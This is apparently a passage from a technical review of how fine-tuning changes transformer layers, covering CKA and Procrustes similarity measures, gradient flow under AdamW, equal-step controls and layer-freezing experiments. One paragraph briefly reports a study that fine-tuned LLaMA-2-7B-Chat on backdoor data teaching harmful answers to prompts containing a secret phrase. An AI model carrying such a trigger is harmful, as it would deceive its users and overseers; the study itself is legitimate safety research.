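In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) also compared the layers of a fine-tuned model with each other. They fine-tuned three encoders (RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA) on twelve tasks and calculated CKA for the special token at the start of each text. The model produces its answer from this token's final vector. In nearly all the RoBERTa and ALBERT models, the layers formed an early group and a late group, similar within each group but sharply different between the two. The early group still resembled the original model's layers, but the late group resembled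 none of them.

If neighbouring late layers have nearly the same activations, most of them may contribute little to the output. Phang and colleagues tested this by sending an intermediate layer's vector straight to the output head, without further training. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned to classify Yelp reviews scored 95.5% without its top four layers and 96.1% with them. The layers whose activations had changed most from the original model were therefore almost unnecessary for this task.

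The same shortcut failed badly in ELECTRA, whose late layers mostly differed from each other. Phang and colleagues suggest this may be because ELECTRA learns in pretraining to spot replaced words instead of filling in missing ones. The early and late groups of layers may therefore depend on how the model was pretrained as well as on fine-tuning.

### Differences accumulate through the layers

The activations in the late layers of RoBERTa and ALBERT could have diverged from the original model's because training changed each of those layers separately. But most of the difference could also have come from earlier layers, through the residual stream.

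Write eₗ for the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' vectors after layer l, and fₗ(x) for what the original layer adds to the stream when it receives x. Primes mark the fine-tuned model. Then

eₗ = eₗ₋₁ + [fₗ(x′ₗ₋₁) − fₗ(xₗ₋₁)] + [f′ₗ(x′ₗ₋₁) − fₗ(x′ₗ₋₁)].

Here eₗ₋₁ is the difference already present in the layer's input. The first bracket is how the layer would respond to its changed input with its old weights, and the second is the effect of its new weights. Only the second bracket depends on how training changed that layer.

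Suppose fine-tuning changes only layer 2 of a four-layer model, and this changes the layer's output by a vector of length 1. Layers 3 and 4 keep their old weights, but each adds half of the incoming difference in the same direction, so the difference grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer. Suppose also that the length of the residual stream doubles at each layer.

| Layer | Weights changed? | Difference in activations | Length of residual stream | Relative difference |
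|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| 2 | Yes | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 3 | No | 1.5 | 20 | 7.5% |
| 4 | No | 2.25 | 40 | 5.6% |

The difference is largest in layer 4, where no weights changed. Dividing by the length of the stream gives the right answer here only because the stream grows faster than the difference. If the stream grew by only 20% per layer, the relative difference would rise from 10% to 12.5% and then 15.6%, and layer 4 would again seem to have changed most. A layer's response to the difference from earlier layers can also partly cancel it. So a rise or fall in the late layers doesn't show where training changed the weights.

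All of ALBERT's layers share one set of weights, so fine-tuning changes every layer's weights identically. Even so, when Phang and colleagues fine-tuned the 24-layer version on a task similar to MNLI, roughly the first 10 layers kept activations like the original model's, while the last 14 did not. This difference must come from the changed weights acting on different inputs at each depth, and from changes accumulating from layer to layer.

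One can isolate a layer's own contribution by giving its old and new versions the same input and comparing their outputs. In the four-layer example, this gives 1 for layer 2 and 0 for the others. This comparison doesn't measure causal importance, which Li and colleagues tested separately and compared with changes in CKA.

### Outliers and large coordinates

CKA can also give misleading results because it depends heavily on whatever varies most. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving a single example far enough can make two otherwise identical sets of activations look almost unrelated. As the distance grows, CKA approaches

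(1/(n − 1)) × (‖x‖² / average ‖xᵢ‖²) × √D,

where n is the number of examples, x is the moved example's original vector after centring, and D is an estimate of how many dimensions the data effectively fill. With 10,000 examples, a vector of typical length and a D of 100, CKA would fall towards 0.001 even though 9,999 vectors had stayed where they were.

In their experiments with image classifiers, CKA collapsed only after the example had moved a long way. Moving a whole class may be more relevant to fine-tuning. They took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 images and shifted one class without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA soon dropped to around zero, although the same linear classifier could still sort both the original and shifted activations with over 90% accuracy. Zhou and Srikumar found that fine-tuning BERT pushes label clusters apart in much the same way.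 A low CKA in a late layer could therefore reflect wider gaps between labels that the original model already distinguished.

Davari and colleagues also trained a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. They could make all the layers look similar, or all look different, while accuracy fell by about half a percentage point from 85.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't optimise for a particular CKA, and the researchers say they don't mean to discredit the measure. But their results show that a CKA value doesn't directly measure how much a network's behaviour has changed.

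CKA can also miss a large change. Kornblith and colleagues showed that it weights each direction in the activations by how much variance the direction explains. Suppose a layer has one coordinate with a standard deviation of 10 and a hundred others with a standard deviation of 1, all uncorrelated. The large coordinate has a variance of 100, which is as much as the other hundred combined. If fine-tuning replaced all the small coordinates with unrelated values and left the large one alone, CKA over a very large sample would still be

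100² / (100² + 100 × 1²) ≈ 0.99.

The Procrustes distance would be about 1.0 out of a maximum of 1.41, so it would reveal the change. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together and mention Procrustes as one that is easy to interpret.

Large coordinates are common enough in language models to cause problems in practice. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between tokens. If one coordinate is 30 before and after fine-tuning, and the rest of the vector has length 3 and turns by 90 degrees, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is still 900/909, or about 0.99. CKA avoids part of this problem because centring removes a large coordinate that is constant across tokens, but centring doesn't help if the coordinate varies.

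Using too few examples can also inflate CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that standard CKA tends towards 1 as the number of entries per vector (p) grows relative to the number of examples (n), even for unrelated data. For two matrices of independent random numbers, the expected value is roughly p/(p + n), which is about 0.89 with 4,096 entries and 500 examples. A debiased version corrects this and can take values from −1 to 1. The bias is usually smaller for real activations because they have fewer effective dimensions than random numbers, but it can still vary between layers and distort a comparison across depth.

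### Averages and single tokens

Averaging activations over tokens before comparing them can hide changes. If fine-tuning moves one token's activation vector by 10 in a 200-token text and leaves the rest alone, the average vector moves by only 0.05. That token's change may be the important one if the task's answer depends on a single word. Averaging over texts can hide even more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

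In *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, Nadipalli (2025) averaged BERT's activations into one vector for each dataset and layer, then measured the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models' vectors. Similarity started near 1 and fell most clearly after layer 10 of 12. It fell more steeply for sorting news headlines by topic than for classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

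Nadipalli attributes the smaller drop for film reviews to the greater complexity of sorting news. But the smaller drop doesn't show that the reviews' activations changed less. If fine-tuning moved positive reviews in one direction and negative reviews equally far in the other, the average activation of a balanced set wouldn't change.

Using only one token has the opposite weakness. Phang and colleagues studied the token that supplies the answer, so its late-layer vectors may change far more than those of other tokens. The last token of a prompt has a similar role in a model that generates text, since the model predicts the next word from that token's final vector. Merchant and colleagues' random sample is less vulnerable to this problem, but it can dilute a change that affects only a few tokens.

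### Layers where the original model's activations shift most

Some researchers use activations to predict, before any fine-tuning, which layers will matter. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) looked for "change-point" layers, whose activations differ sharply from those of neighbouring layers. They scored each layer by its average CKA with the two layers before it and the two after it, using the last token of each input. A low score marks a change point.

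Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, restored the old weights in each set of five consecutive layers in turn, and measured the loss on test data. A large rise in loss meant that the model needed the changes fine-tuning had made in those layers. They describe these layers as the most affected by fine-tuning, but the test doesn't measure how much the layers' weights or activations changed. Replacing weights does avoid mistaking a difference passed on from earlier layers for one that arises in the layers being tested.

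The two measurements agreed in five models that had already been trained to chat or follow instructions, namely four Llama models (7, 8 and 13 billion parameters, and a smaller one) and Phi-3-mini. On five datasets, including GSM8K, the rank correlation between a layer's CKA score and the rise in loss ranged from −0.51 to −0.97. Layers whose activations shifted most before fine-tuning therefore tended to be the ones whose new weights mattered most afterwards. Within each model, the ranking of layers was also fairly consistent across datasets.

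In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the model the researchers studied most closely, activations shifted mainly between layers 8 and 14 of 32, a relative depth of about 0.25 to 0.44, and changed little from layer to layer after layer 15. Restoring layers in the middle also raised the loss most, but this test is less informative about the layers right next to the output because the replaced groups were never centred on the first two or last two layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a different pattern, so the position varies between models.

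The correlations may also look stronger than they are. Neighbouring groups share four of their five layers, so both the loss and the averaged CKA score change smoothly with depth. Two smooth curves with a dip and a peak in roughly the same place will produce a high rank correlation even if they are unrelated.

Two training experiments provide more direct support. When Liu and colleagues trained only the five layers of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with the lowest CKA scores, test loss over the first 50 steps came close to that of full fine-tuning. Training the five with the highest scores worked less well. In the other experiment, they fine-tuned the model on data that taught it to give harmful answers to requests containing a secret phrase. GPT-4 gave the highest harmfulness rating to 35.0% of the answers after full fine-tuning, 17.7% with the five highest-scoring layers frozen, and 9.0% with the five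 lowest-scoring layers frozen.

The link was largely absent in the one model that had only been pretrained, the base version of LLaMA-2-7B, where correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. Liu and colleagues treat the base model as an earlier stage of the chat model's training, which would mean the link develops during instruction tuning. With only one base model tested, it's hard to know whether that holds generally. For now, change points are better evidence about further training of a chat model than about the first fine-tuning after pretraining.

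## Do late layers change most only because they get larger updates?

If the error signal weakens on its way back from the output, training may change the late layers' weights more at every step. Their activations could then change most even on a task that any layer could have learned. Billa tested this explanation by giving every layer updates of the same relative size. Late layers still changed most in GPT-2, but the pattern disappeared in a small Pythia model.

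### How the error signal reaches each layer

Training works out the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a slight change in each number on the model's error. The calculation starts at the output and runs backwards. If gₗ is the gradient for the residual stream after layer l, then

gₗ₋₁ = gₗ + Jₗᵀgₗ,

where the matrix Jₗ holds the derivatives of what layer l adds to the stream. The first term passes back unchanged because the layer adds to the stream without replacing it. The gradient for a weight matrix then combines the gradient at the matrix's output with the input it received, so its size depends on both.

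The formula applies to Pre-LN models, such as GPT-2, OPT-125m, Pythia and CodeGen, which normalise the input to each attention or feed-forward part but not the stream itself. BERT and RoBERTa use the older Post-LN arrangement, which normalises the stream after each part adds its output. Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation σ, so each normalisation in a Post-LN model also divides the gradient by roughly σ during backpropagation.

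*Mix-LN* (2024) reports that σ gradually grows above 1 during training. If σ were 1.2 at all 24 normalisations of a 12-layer model, the gradient would be about 80 times weaker at the input than at the output, ignoring the layers' own derivatives. But those derivatives can matter, and *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) cautions that this kind of algebra doesn't bound the full gradient.

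*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proved that at initialisation, a Post-LN model has large expected gradients near the output, while a Pre-LN model's gradients neither explode nor vanish. *NormFormer* (2021) compared the gradients of one feed-forward matrix in various layers of a 12-layer language model at the start of training. The gradients were much larger in the later layers under Post-LN, but in the early layers under Pre-LN. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) also derives larger gradients in the early layers of Pre-LN models at initialisation.

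The usual argument that layers closer to the loss get larger gradients therefore fits BERT, but in GPT-2 and Pythia the earlier layers may get larger gradients. These results describe models at the start of pretraining, and gradients may be distributed differently in a pretrained model.

### Why a larger gradient needn't mean a larger step

Billa trained every model with AdamW, the most common optimiser for language models. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. With the usual settings, a gradient g changes them to

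m ← 0.9m + 0.1g and v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²,

and the weight then moves by about

η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW also shrinks all weights very slightly at each step.

If a weight's gradient is 0.001 at every step, m and √v both settle at 0.001 and the weight moves by η, as it would if the gradient were 0.1 at every step. But if the gradient alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, m stays close to zero and the weight moves by about a twentieth of η. AdamW therefore takes large steps on weights whose gradients are consistent, and the size of the gradient matters little unless it is close to ε.

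Late layers could still receive larger updates relative to the size of their weights, even if their gradients are no larger than those of earlier layers, because their weights are smaller or their gradients are more consistent.

### Depth profiles in 240 runs

Billa studied 15 models with about 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The main nine are three encoders (BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa), four transformers that generate text (GPT-2 medium, OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and CodeGen-350M), the state-space model Mamba and the recurrent network RWKV. The other six are larger versions of OPT and Pythia.

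All the models trained on sentences from Wikipedia. One objective was the model's own pretraining task, which for the text generators is predicting the next token (causal language modelling). Another was restoring missing spans of text, and the BERT models also had to judge whether one sentence followed another. The other two, SimCSE and Barlow Twins, train the vector for a whole sentence, and Billa groups them as contrastive. SimCSE pulls together the vectors from two slightly different passes over the same sentence and pushes other sentences' vectors away. Barlow Twins also matches two versions of a sentence, while reducing the overlap between the vector's coordinates.

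Each of the nine models trained on each of its objectives under five standard conditions:

- a learning rate that falls by 5% per layer from the top down (the default condition)
- the same learning rate in every layer
- LoRA adapters in all layers
- frozen normalisation weights
- a frozen lower half

That makes 190 runs. Another 20 used the equal-step control, 16 repeated earlier runs with different random seeds, and 14 used the larger models.

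Billa recorded activations on 290 short inputs before and after training, averaged them over the tokens of each input, and calculated the Procrustes distance at relative depths of 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 and 1.00. The slope of a straight line fitted to the seven distances summarises how the distance changes with depth. A slope of 0.5 means that the fitted distance rises by 0.5 from input to output. The maximum possible distance is about 1.41.

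The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs. The exception was CodeGen trained on Barlow Twins with frozen normalisation weights, at −0.03. The larger models also had positive slopes in all 12 standard runs. For OPT on causal language modelling, the slope stayed between 0.179 and 0.219 from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, although the models above 1.4 billion were trained only with LoRA adapters. In four other models, Li and colleagues also found that CKA changed most between a relative depth of about 0.9 and the output.

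The slope can be positive even when the largest change comes before the output. In 16 of the 190 profiles, the distance peaked before the output, and 13 of these were from Pythia-160m or CodeGen. When Pythia-160m trained on SimCSE under the default condition, for example, the distance was 0.132 at a depth of 0.10, 1.18 at 0.40 and 0.571 at the output. The slope was still 0.418 because the first measured depth had changed so little.

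The default condition also gives later layers higher learning rates, but this hardly affects the result. The rate falls by 5% per layer from the top down, so the lowest layer trains at about 57% of the top layer's rate in a 12-layer model and about 31% in a 24-layer model. On causal language modelling, GPT-2's slope was 0.513 with this reduction and 0.523 with a uniform rate, and Pythia-160m's was 0.131 with the reduction and 0.126 without it.

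### Steeper profiles for less familiar objectives

The slope varied more with the training objective. BERT-base averaged 0.259 on filling in masked words, its main pretraining task, but 0.533 on SimCSE and 1.089 on judging whether one sentence followed another. Billa proposes estimating the slope before any fine-tuning by running the same text through the pretrained model under two objectives and computing the gradients of each loss with respect to the last layer's activations. The objective distance is the Procrustes distance between the two sets of gradients. A simpler version uses the cosine similarity between the average gradients.

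Objectives further from pretraining usually had steeper profiles. The rank correlation between distance and slope was positive in eight of the nine models with the Procrustes version and in all nine with the cosine version. The evidence is weaker than those counts suggest, because each correlation uses only four or five objectives, one of which has a distance of zero by definition. The models also aren't independent tests, since the objectives rank in the same order in BERT-base and BERT-large.

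A distant objective also has to be learnable to have this effect. Restoring missing spans was the most distant objective for Mamba by the cosine measure. But Mamba, which reads only from left to right, barely improved at it, and the slope was about the same as for causal language modelling.

The steep profile for sentence pairs may come from an unusually consistent error. BERT's existing output head predicted that the second sentence followed the first in 88% of cases, although the labels were balanced, so most examples needed a similar correction. AdamW turns consistent gradients into large steps. Billa attributes the steepness to both this consistent signal and the distance between the objectives.

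### How much of the change is at the output

Billa also calculated the share of each model's total change that occurred at the last measured depth, using 1 − CKA as the measure of change. Averaged over objectives and standard conditions, this share was 41% in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia-160m, 56% in CodeGen, 98% in GPT-2 and 100% in OPT-125m. It would have been 14% if all seven depths had changed equally.

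The change looks more concentrated under CKA than under Procrustes distance. For small changes, 1 − CKA grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a layer that moved half as far as another scores only about a quarter as high. The next table compares the two measures for runs on each model's main pretraining objective under the default condition.

| Model | Share at the output, by CKA | Share at the output, by Procrustes distance |
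|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 44% | 27% |
| Pythia-160m | 59% | 28% |
| CodeGen-350M | 62% | 25% |
| OPT-125m | 100% | 56% |
| GPT-2 medium | 99% | 62% |

GPT-2 and OPT still stand out by Procrustes distance, but much less sharply.

In GPT-2, a few huge activations may also hide changes in the earlier layers. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that many language models have a handful of activations thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA-2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. These activations appear after an early layer, keep nearly the same value whatever the text, and shrink in the last few layers. In GPT-2, they occur only on the first token.

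Averaging over tokens makes such a constant vary with the length of the text. If one coordinate of the first token is 3,000, it adds 300 to the average for a 10-token text and 200 to the average for a 15-token text. Centring doesn't remove this variation. If it accounted for 99.9% of the variance at some depth, fine-tuning could replace everything else with unrelated values and the Procrustes distance would still be at most about 0.045, with 1 − CKA below 0.001.

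GPT-2's profile fits this explanation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that the length of the first token's vector in GPT-2 Medium grows sharply at layer 3 and falls back in the final layers. On causal language modelling, Billa measured a distance of 0.081 at a depth of 0.10, just before that layer, and 0.045 at a depth of 0.25. The distance then rose to 0.147 at a depth of 0.90 and jumped to 0.795 at the output. Leaving the first token out of the average would show how much of that jump remains without it.

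The final normalisation could contribute too. Pre-LN models normalise each token's vector before the output head, which brings a very large first-token vector down to the same scale as the others. If the last measurement comes after this step and the one at depth 0.90 comes before it, the two aren't directly comparable. BERT normalises in every layer, and its change on masked words rises gradually, from 0.066 at the first measured depth to 0.243 at 0.90 and 0.330 at the output. But Pythia and CodeGen also have a final normalisation, and their change is less concentrated than GPT-2's, so normalisation alone can't explain the difference.

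### Making every layer take the same relative step

Billa's equal-step control changes the size of each layer's update but keeps its direction. At every training step, it works as follows:

1. Save a copy of each layer's weights, W.
2. Let AdamW update the model as usual, and call the resulting change U.
3. For each layer, calculate the norms ‖W‖ and ‖U‖ over all the layer's weights together.
4. Replace the layer's new weights with W + (0.001 × ‖W‖ / ‖U‖) × U.

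Each layer's update then has a norm equal to 0.1% of the layer's weight norm. Suppose two layers both have a weight norm of 50, and AdamW produces an update with norm 0.02 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The target norm for both updates is 0.05, so the rule multiplies the first by 2.5 and the second by 0.25. The embeddings and other weights outside the layers form one more group.

If unequal relative updates were the only reason for the late-layer pattern, the slope should disappear. The table gives the results for the five models Billa tested, each on its main pretraining objective. The average change is the mean Procrustes distance over the seven depths.

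| Model | Slope, default | Slope, uniform rate | Slope, equal-step | Average change, default | Average change, equal-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.265 | 0.257 | 0.238 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.223 | 0.296 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.523 | 0.605 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.126 | 0.000 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.267 | 0.160 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

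GPT-2's slope increased with equal steps, so larger relative updates in the late layers can't have produced it. However, nearly all of the slope comes from the measurement at the output. Without that point, the slope is about 0.09 under the default condition and 0.11 with equal steps. If the normalisation or the first token distorts the output measurement, it does so in both runs.

Pythia-160m's layers changed by different amounts, even though its slope was zero. With equal steps, the distance rose from 0.373 at a depth of 0.10 to 0.956 at 0.40, then fell to 0.479 at the output, a pattern that a straight line can't describe.

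Billa chose the 0.1% step so that total change would be comparable to that in standard training, but the last two columns show that the average change was about twice as large, and five times as large in Pythia-160m. At the learning rate used, 0.00002, a layer with weights of around 0.02 would move by about 0.1% only if AdamW received perfectly consistent gradients. The rule moves every layer that far even when its gradients mostly cancel out. Pythia's flat slope may therefore reflect the much greater movement as well as the more even updates. A smaller step that kept the average change at 0.14 would separate these two effects.

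BERT's results are also harder to interpret because its standard runs made three passes through the data and its equal-step runs made only one. The other four models trained for one pass in both cases, so their comparisons don't have this problem.

### Contrastive objectives

Equal steps had a larger effect on the contrastive objectives. With SimCSE, the slope fell from 0.849 to −0.006 in GPT-2 and from 0.332 to −0.233 in OPT-125m, and it also turned negative in Pythia-160m and CodeGen. With Barlow Twins, the slope turned negative in Pythia-160m and CodeGen but stayed positive in GPT-2 and OPT-125m. BERT's slope stayed positive with both objectives.

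Billa explains that contrastive objectives produce almost no gradient in the early layers of text-generating models, so the rule enlarges updates that are mostly noise. This is plausible, but small gradients alone aren't enough, because AdamW would already have enlarged them if they were consistent. They must have been either inconsistent or close to ε. Measuring each layer's update before the rescaling would show which was the case.

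The noise explanation also limits what one can conclude from the flat slopes. When GPT-2 was trained with SimCSE and equal steps, its distances were between 0.97 and 1.13 at all seven depths, not far below the maximum of 1.41. Training had left almost no resemblance to the original activations at any depth. The flat slopes therefore don't show that the late layers changed most in the ordinary run merely because they took larger steps, although Billa describes the contrastive pattern as overwhelmingly driven by gradient size.

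A slope that remains can still be misleading in such runs. BERT's slope on SimCSE rose from 0.546 to 0.668, but its distances were above 1 from a depth of 0.25 onwards. Most of the slope came from the smaller change, 0.509, at the first measured depth.

### Sequential and parallel blocks

Billa links the mixed results to the way a layer combines its two parts. BERT, OPT and GPT-2 have sequential blocks, while Pythia and CodeGen have parallel ones. If A is the attention part and F the feed-forward part, a layer's output for an input x is

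x + A(x) + F(x + A(x)) in a sequential block, and
x + A(x) + F(x) in a parallel block.

When training changes the attention weights in a sequential block, the feed-forward part of the same layer receives different input. In a parallel block, the change affects only the feed-forward parts of later layers. Billa suggests that sequential blocks therefore push a model's adaptation towards its final layer, while parallel blocks let it spread over more layers, but presents this as a heuristic account rather than a demonstrated mechanism.

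With equal steps, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 runs with sequential blocks and in 2 of 8 with parallel blocks. Billa gets the second count by treating Pythia-160m's slope of +0.018 on restoring missing spans as a collapse. Elsewhere, Billa reports that slopes survived in 7 of 8 runs of the text-generating models on causal language modelling and missing spans, which is correct only if +0.018 counts as survival. Under standard training, Pythia-160m's slope on missing spans had a standard deviation of 0.025 across three random seeds, so a single value of 0.018 is hard to distinguish from zero.

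Larger models weaken the link further. Billa repeated the equal-step test on causal language modelling with OPT-1.3B and Pythia-1.4B, keeping the number of steps and effective batch size used for the small models. The slope fell from 0.296 in the small OPT model to 0.099 in OPT-1.3B, but rose from zero in the small Pythia model to 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B. The order of the two designs reversed, though Billa describes the gap between them as narrowing.

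The larger size has only one model of each block type, and each model had a single equal-step run, so the cause could be scale, chance or another difference between the OPT and Pythia families. Billa acknowledges that isolating the effect of block type would require models that are otherwise identical, including in their pretraining data.

### Why a slope can survive equal steps

Differences accumulate in the residual stream even when every layer gets an equal update, so the surviving slopes don't prove that the late layers learned more than the others. Suppose each layer of a 12-layer model adds a new difference of length 1, at right angles to the earlier ones, and the stream has a constant length of 100. The relative difference grows from 1% after layer 1 to √12/100, or about 3.5%, after layer 12, even though every layer contributed equally.

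We therefore shouldn't expect a slope of zero from a model whose layers all learn equally. A better baseline would be the slope measured after giving every layer updates of the same size in random directions. Only a steeper slope than that would suggest that something is particular to the late layers.

Updates of the same relative size may also have different effects, since a 0.1% change may alter one layer's output far more than another's. Billa notes that one could instead weight each update by how sensitive the model's predictions are to it, but that this would take much more computation.

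The training tasks also limit the conclusions. Billa didn't test instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and causal language modelling on Wikipedia is closer to further pretraining than to learning a new skill. Like SFT, though, it raises the probability of given text, so it is the most relevant of the objectives for models that learn from written answers. The experiments provide little guidance on RLVR, which usually changes the weights much less.

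Within those limits, the control shows that BERT-base, OPT-125m and GPT-2 change most near the output even when every layer takes equal relative steps on the pretraining objective. In CodeGen, equal steps reduced the slope by about 40%, which suggests that update size explains part of the pattern. Update size could explain all of the pattern in Pythia-160m, but evidently not in Pythia-1.4B.

Billa goes further and considers freezing the lower layers or placing adapters late to be well supported for text generators with sequential blocks, but that doesn't follow from the profiles. GPT-2's activations may change most at the output even if the updates that improve its performance are in the middle layers. Only training some layers without the others can show where those updates are.

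## Training some layers and freezing the rest

To find out which layers can learn a task, researchers train some of them, keep the others at their pretrained weights, and compare the result with full fine-tuning. In BERT, training only the last quarter of the layers is nearly enough for some classification tasks. In OLMo 2, Zhao and colleagues got their best scores on grade-school mathematics by training layers nearer the middle. But those scores are all far below what OLMo 2's developers report for the model before any fine-tuning, so training the middle layers may have just done less damage to the model's existing ability in mathematics rather than teaching it a new one.

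### What a restricted run can show

Let A(S) be the model's score after training only the layers in a set S, A(none) its score before training, and A(all) its score after training every layer. The share of the gain that S recovers is

R(S) = (A(S) − A(none)) / (A(all) − A(none)).

If R(S) is close to 1, training S alone is enough to get nearly all the gain from full fine-tuning, but training other sets may be enough too. In the invented four-layer model that answers addition questions, full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 25% to 80%. Training layer 2 alone recovered 98% of that gain, while training layer 1 alone recovered 64%, layer 3 18% and layer 4 9%. These shares add up to 189% because layers 1 and 2 can each learn much of the same conversion. R(S) therefore doesn't measure how much of the skill S contains in the fully fine-tuned model.

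A low R(S) is harder to interpret because the trained layers may be unable to learn the task, or the run may have used a poor learning rate or stopped too early. Testing whether the task needs changes in a particular layer requires freezing that layer and training all the others. If the score stays about the same, the other layers can compensate.

A fair comparison also has to control the number of trainable parameters. A LoRA adapter's size is proportional to its rank, so rank 8 in all 32 layers of a model uses as many parameters as rank 32 in eight of them. The learning rate matters too, because training fewer layers can change the model less overall. If each trained layer moves the same distance, training a quarter of the layers moves the whole model half as far, since the total distance is the square root of the sum of the squared layer distances. Researchers should therefore tune the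 learning rate and training length separately for each set of layers.

Results also vary by chance. Repeating a run with different random seeds shows how much training varies. Testing on a limited number of questions adds more uncertainty. A score p on n questions has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 3 percentage points for a score of 30% on 200 questions.

### How many late layers BERT and RoBERTa need

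Lee and colleagues froze the embeddings and the first N layers of BERT and RoBERTa, with N ranging from half of the layers to all of them. They always trained the output layer, since each new task needs its own, and averaged the results over five runs. To reach 90% of the score from full fine-tuning, they had to train the last 3 of 12 layers in the smaller BERT, 5 of 12 in the smaller RoBERTa, 6 of 24 in the larger BERT and 7 of 24 in the larger RoBERTa. These figures exclude one task, CoLA, which they treated as an outlier.

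This criterion is lenient because it counts what the model can do without training any transformer layer. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, training only the output layer of the smaller BERT gave 84.9%, which is already 92% of the 92.7% from full fine-tuning. The share of the gain recovered, using the output-layer score as A(none), is more informative.

| Task | Output layer only | Last 3 layers | All 12 layers | Share of gain recovered |
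|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 78.1 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 93% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 56.4 | 82.0 | 84.2 | 92% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 74.5 | 89.5 | 91.4 | 89% |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 72.0 | 85.3 | 87.9 | 84% |
| SST-2 | 84.9 | 90.8 | 92.7 | 76% |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 29.4 | 47.5 | 58.3 | 63% |
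| RTE (a smaller task like MNLI) | 57.5 | 62.3 | 67.6 | 48% |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 81.5 | 85.4 | 90.3 | 44% |

Fine-tuning only the last three layers recovers nearly all of the gain from full fine-tuning on STS-B and MNLI, but less than half of it on RTE and MRPC. Some of the shortfall could come from the learning rate, because Lee and colleagues reused the best settings for the full model in every run with frozen layers.

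Every set of layers they trained was also next to the output, as in Merchant and colleagues' freezing test on BERT. Three layers from the beginning or middle might have worked as well. The results are evidence that late layers can learn some tasks, but not that only late layers can.

Lee and colleagues found that both 24-layer models scored slightly higher on SST-2 with the first 12 to 16 layers frozen, and they suggest that the models may have more trainable weights than this task needs. Training only some layers can therefore beat full fine-tuning simply because fewer weights change, regardless of which layers they are in.

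### Learned masks over individual matrices

Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, use the training data to choose which layers to freeze. They use "layer" to mean a single weight matrix, so LLaMA 2-7B has 225 layers, seven in each of its 32 transformer blocks plus the output head.

Their method first trains LoRA adapters on every matrix until the loss is stable. It then holds the adapters fixed and gives each matrix a score s, which scales that matrix's update:

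W + β · σ(s) · BA.

Here β is a constant and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts only the scores to reduce the loss. A matrix ends up with a low score if the model does as well, or better, with less of that matrix's update. This step identifies which updates the trained model uses. To test whether training only the other matrices is enough, Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned the model again with the low-scoring matrices frozen.

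They ranked the matrices after training on each of three datasets of instructions and answers, which had 1,000, 10,000 and 52,000 examples. To compare two rankings, they took the top 75% of each and divided the number of matrices in both lists by the number in at least one. This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, was between 0.89 and 0.93 for rankings from different datasets.

Two random selections of 75% would have an expected similarity of about 0.6, which makes the overlap less striking. In LLaMA 2-7B, a similarity of 0.9 means that two lists of 169 matrices share about 160, compared with 127 by chance. Still, two runs on the same data with different seeds had similarities of 0.91 or 0.92, so changing the dataset affected the ranking only slightly more than changing the seed. Between LLaMA 2-7B and Mistral-7B the similarity was only 0.66 to 0.75, closer to chance than to the agreement within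 one model. Shi and colleagues nevertheless consider it feasible to transfer a ranking between models.

The results below are from training only the highest-ranked matrices of Mistral-7B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. GPT-4o graded the answers to the two sets of conversation prompts.

| Share of matrices trained | MMLU | Vicuna prompts | MT-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
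| All | 61.95 | 6.25 | 4.68 |
| Top 30% | 61.89 | 6.27 | 4.75 |
| Top 20% | 61.83 | 6.12 | 4.53 |
| Top 10% | 62.09 | 5.99 | 4.39 |

Training the top 30% was sufficient by these measures, but showing that the ranking helped would require a comparison with a random 30%. Shi and colleagues' random controls don't provide one, because they froze only about a quarter of the matrices in LLaMA 2-7B and trained the rest. The MT-Bench score was 3.98 with everything trained, 3.96 and 3.89 with two random selections frozen, 3.99 with the last matrices frozen and 3.71 with the first ones frozen. Of these selections, only freezing the first matrices clearly lowered the score.

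Freezing the lowest-ranked quarter of the layers gave 4.15, a gain of 0.17 over training all of them. But the main results table gives 4.33 for what appears to be the same run (the other three scores are identical), and this discrepancy of 0.18 is about as large as the gain.

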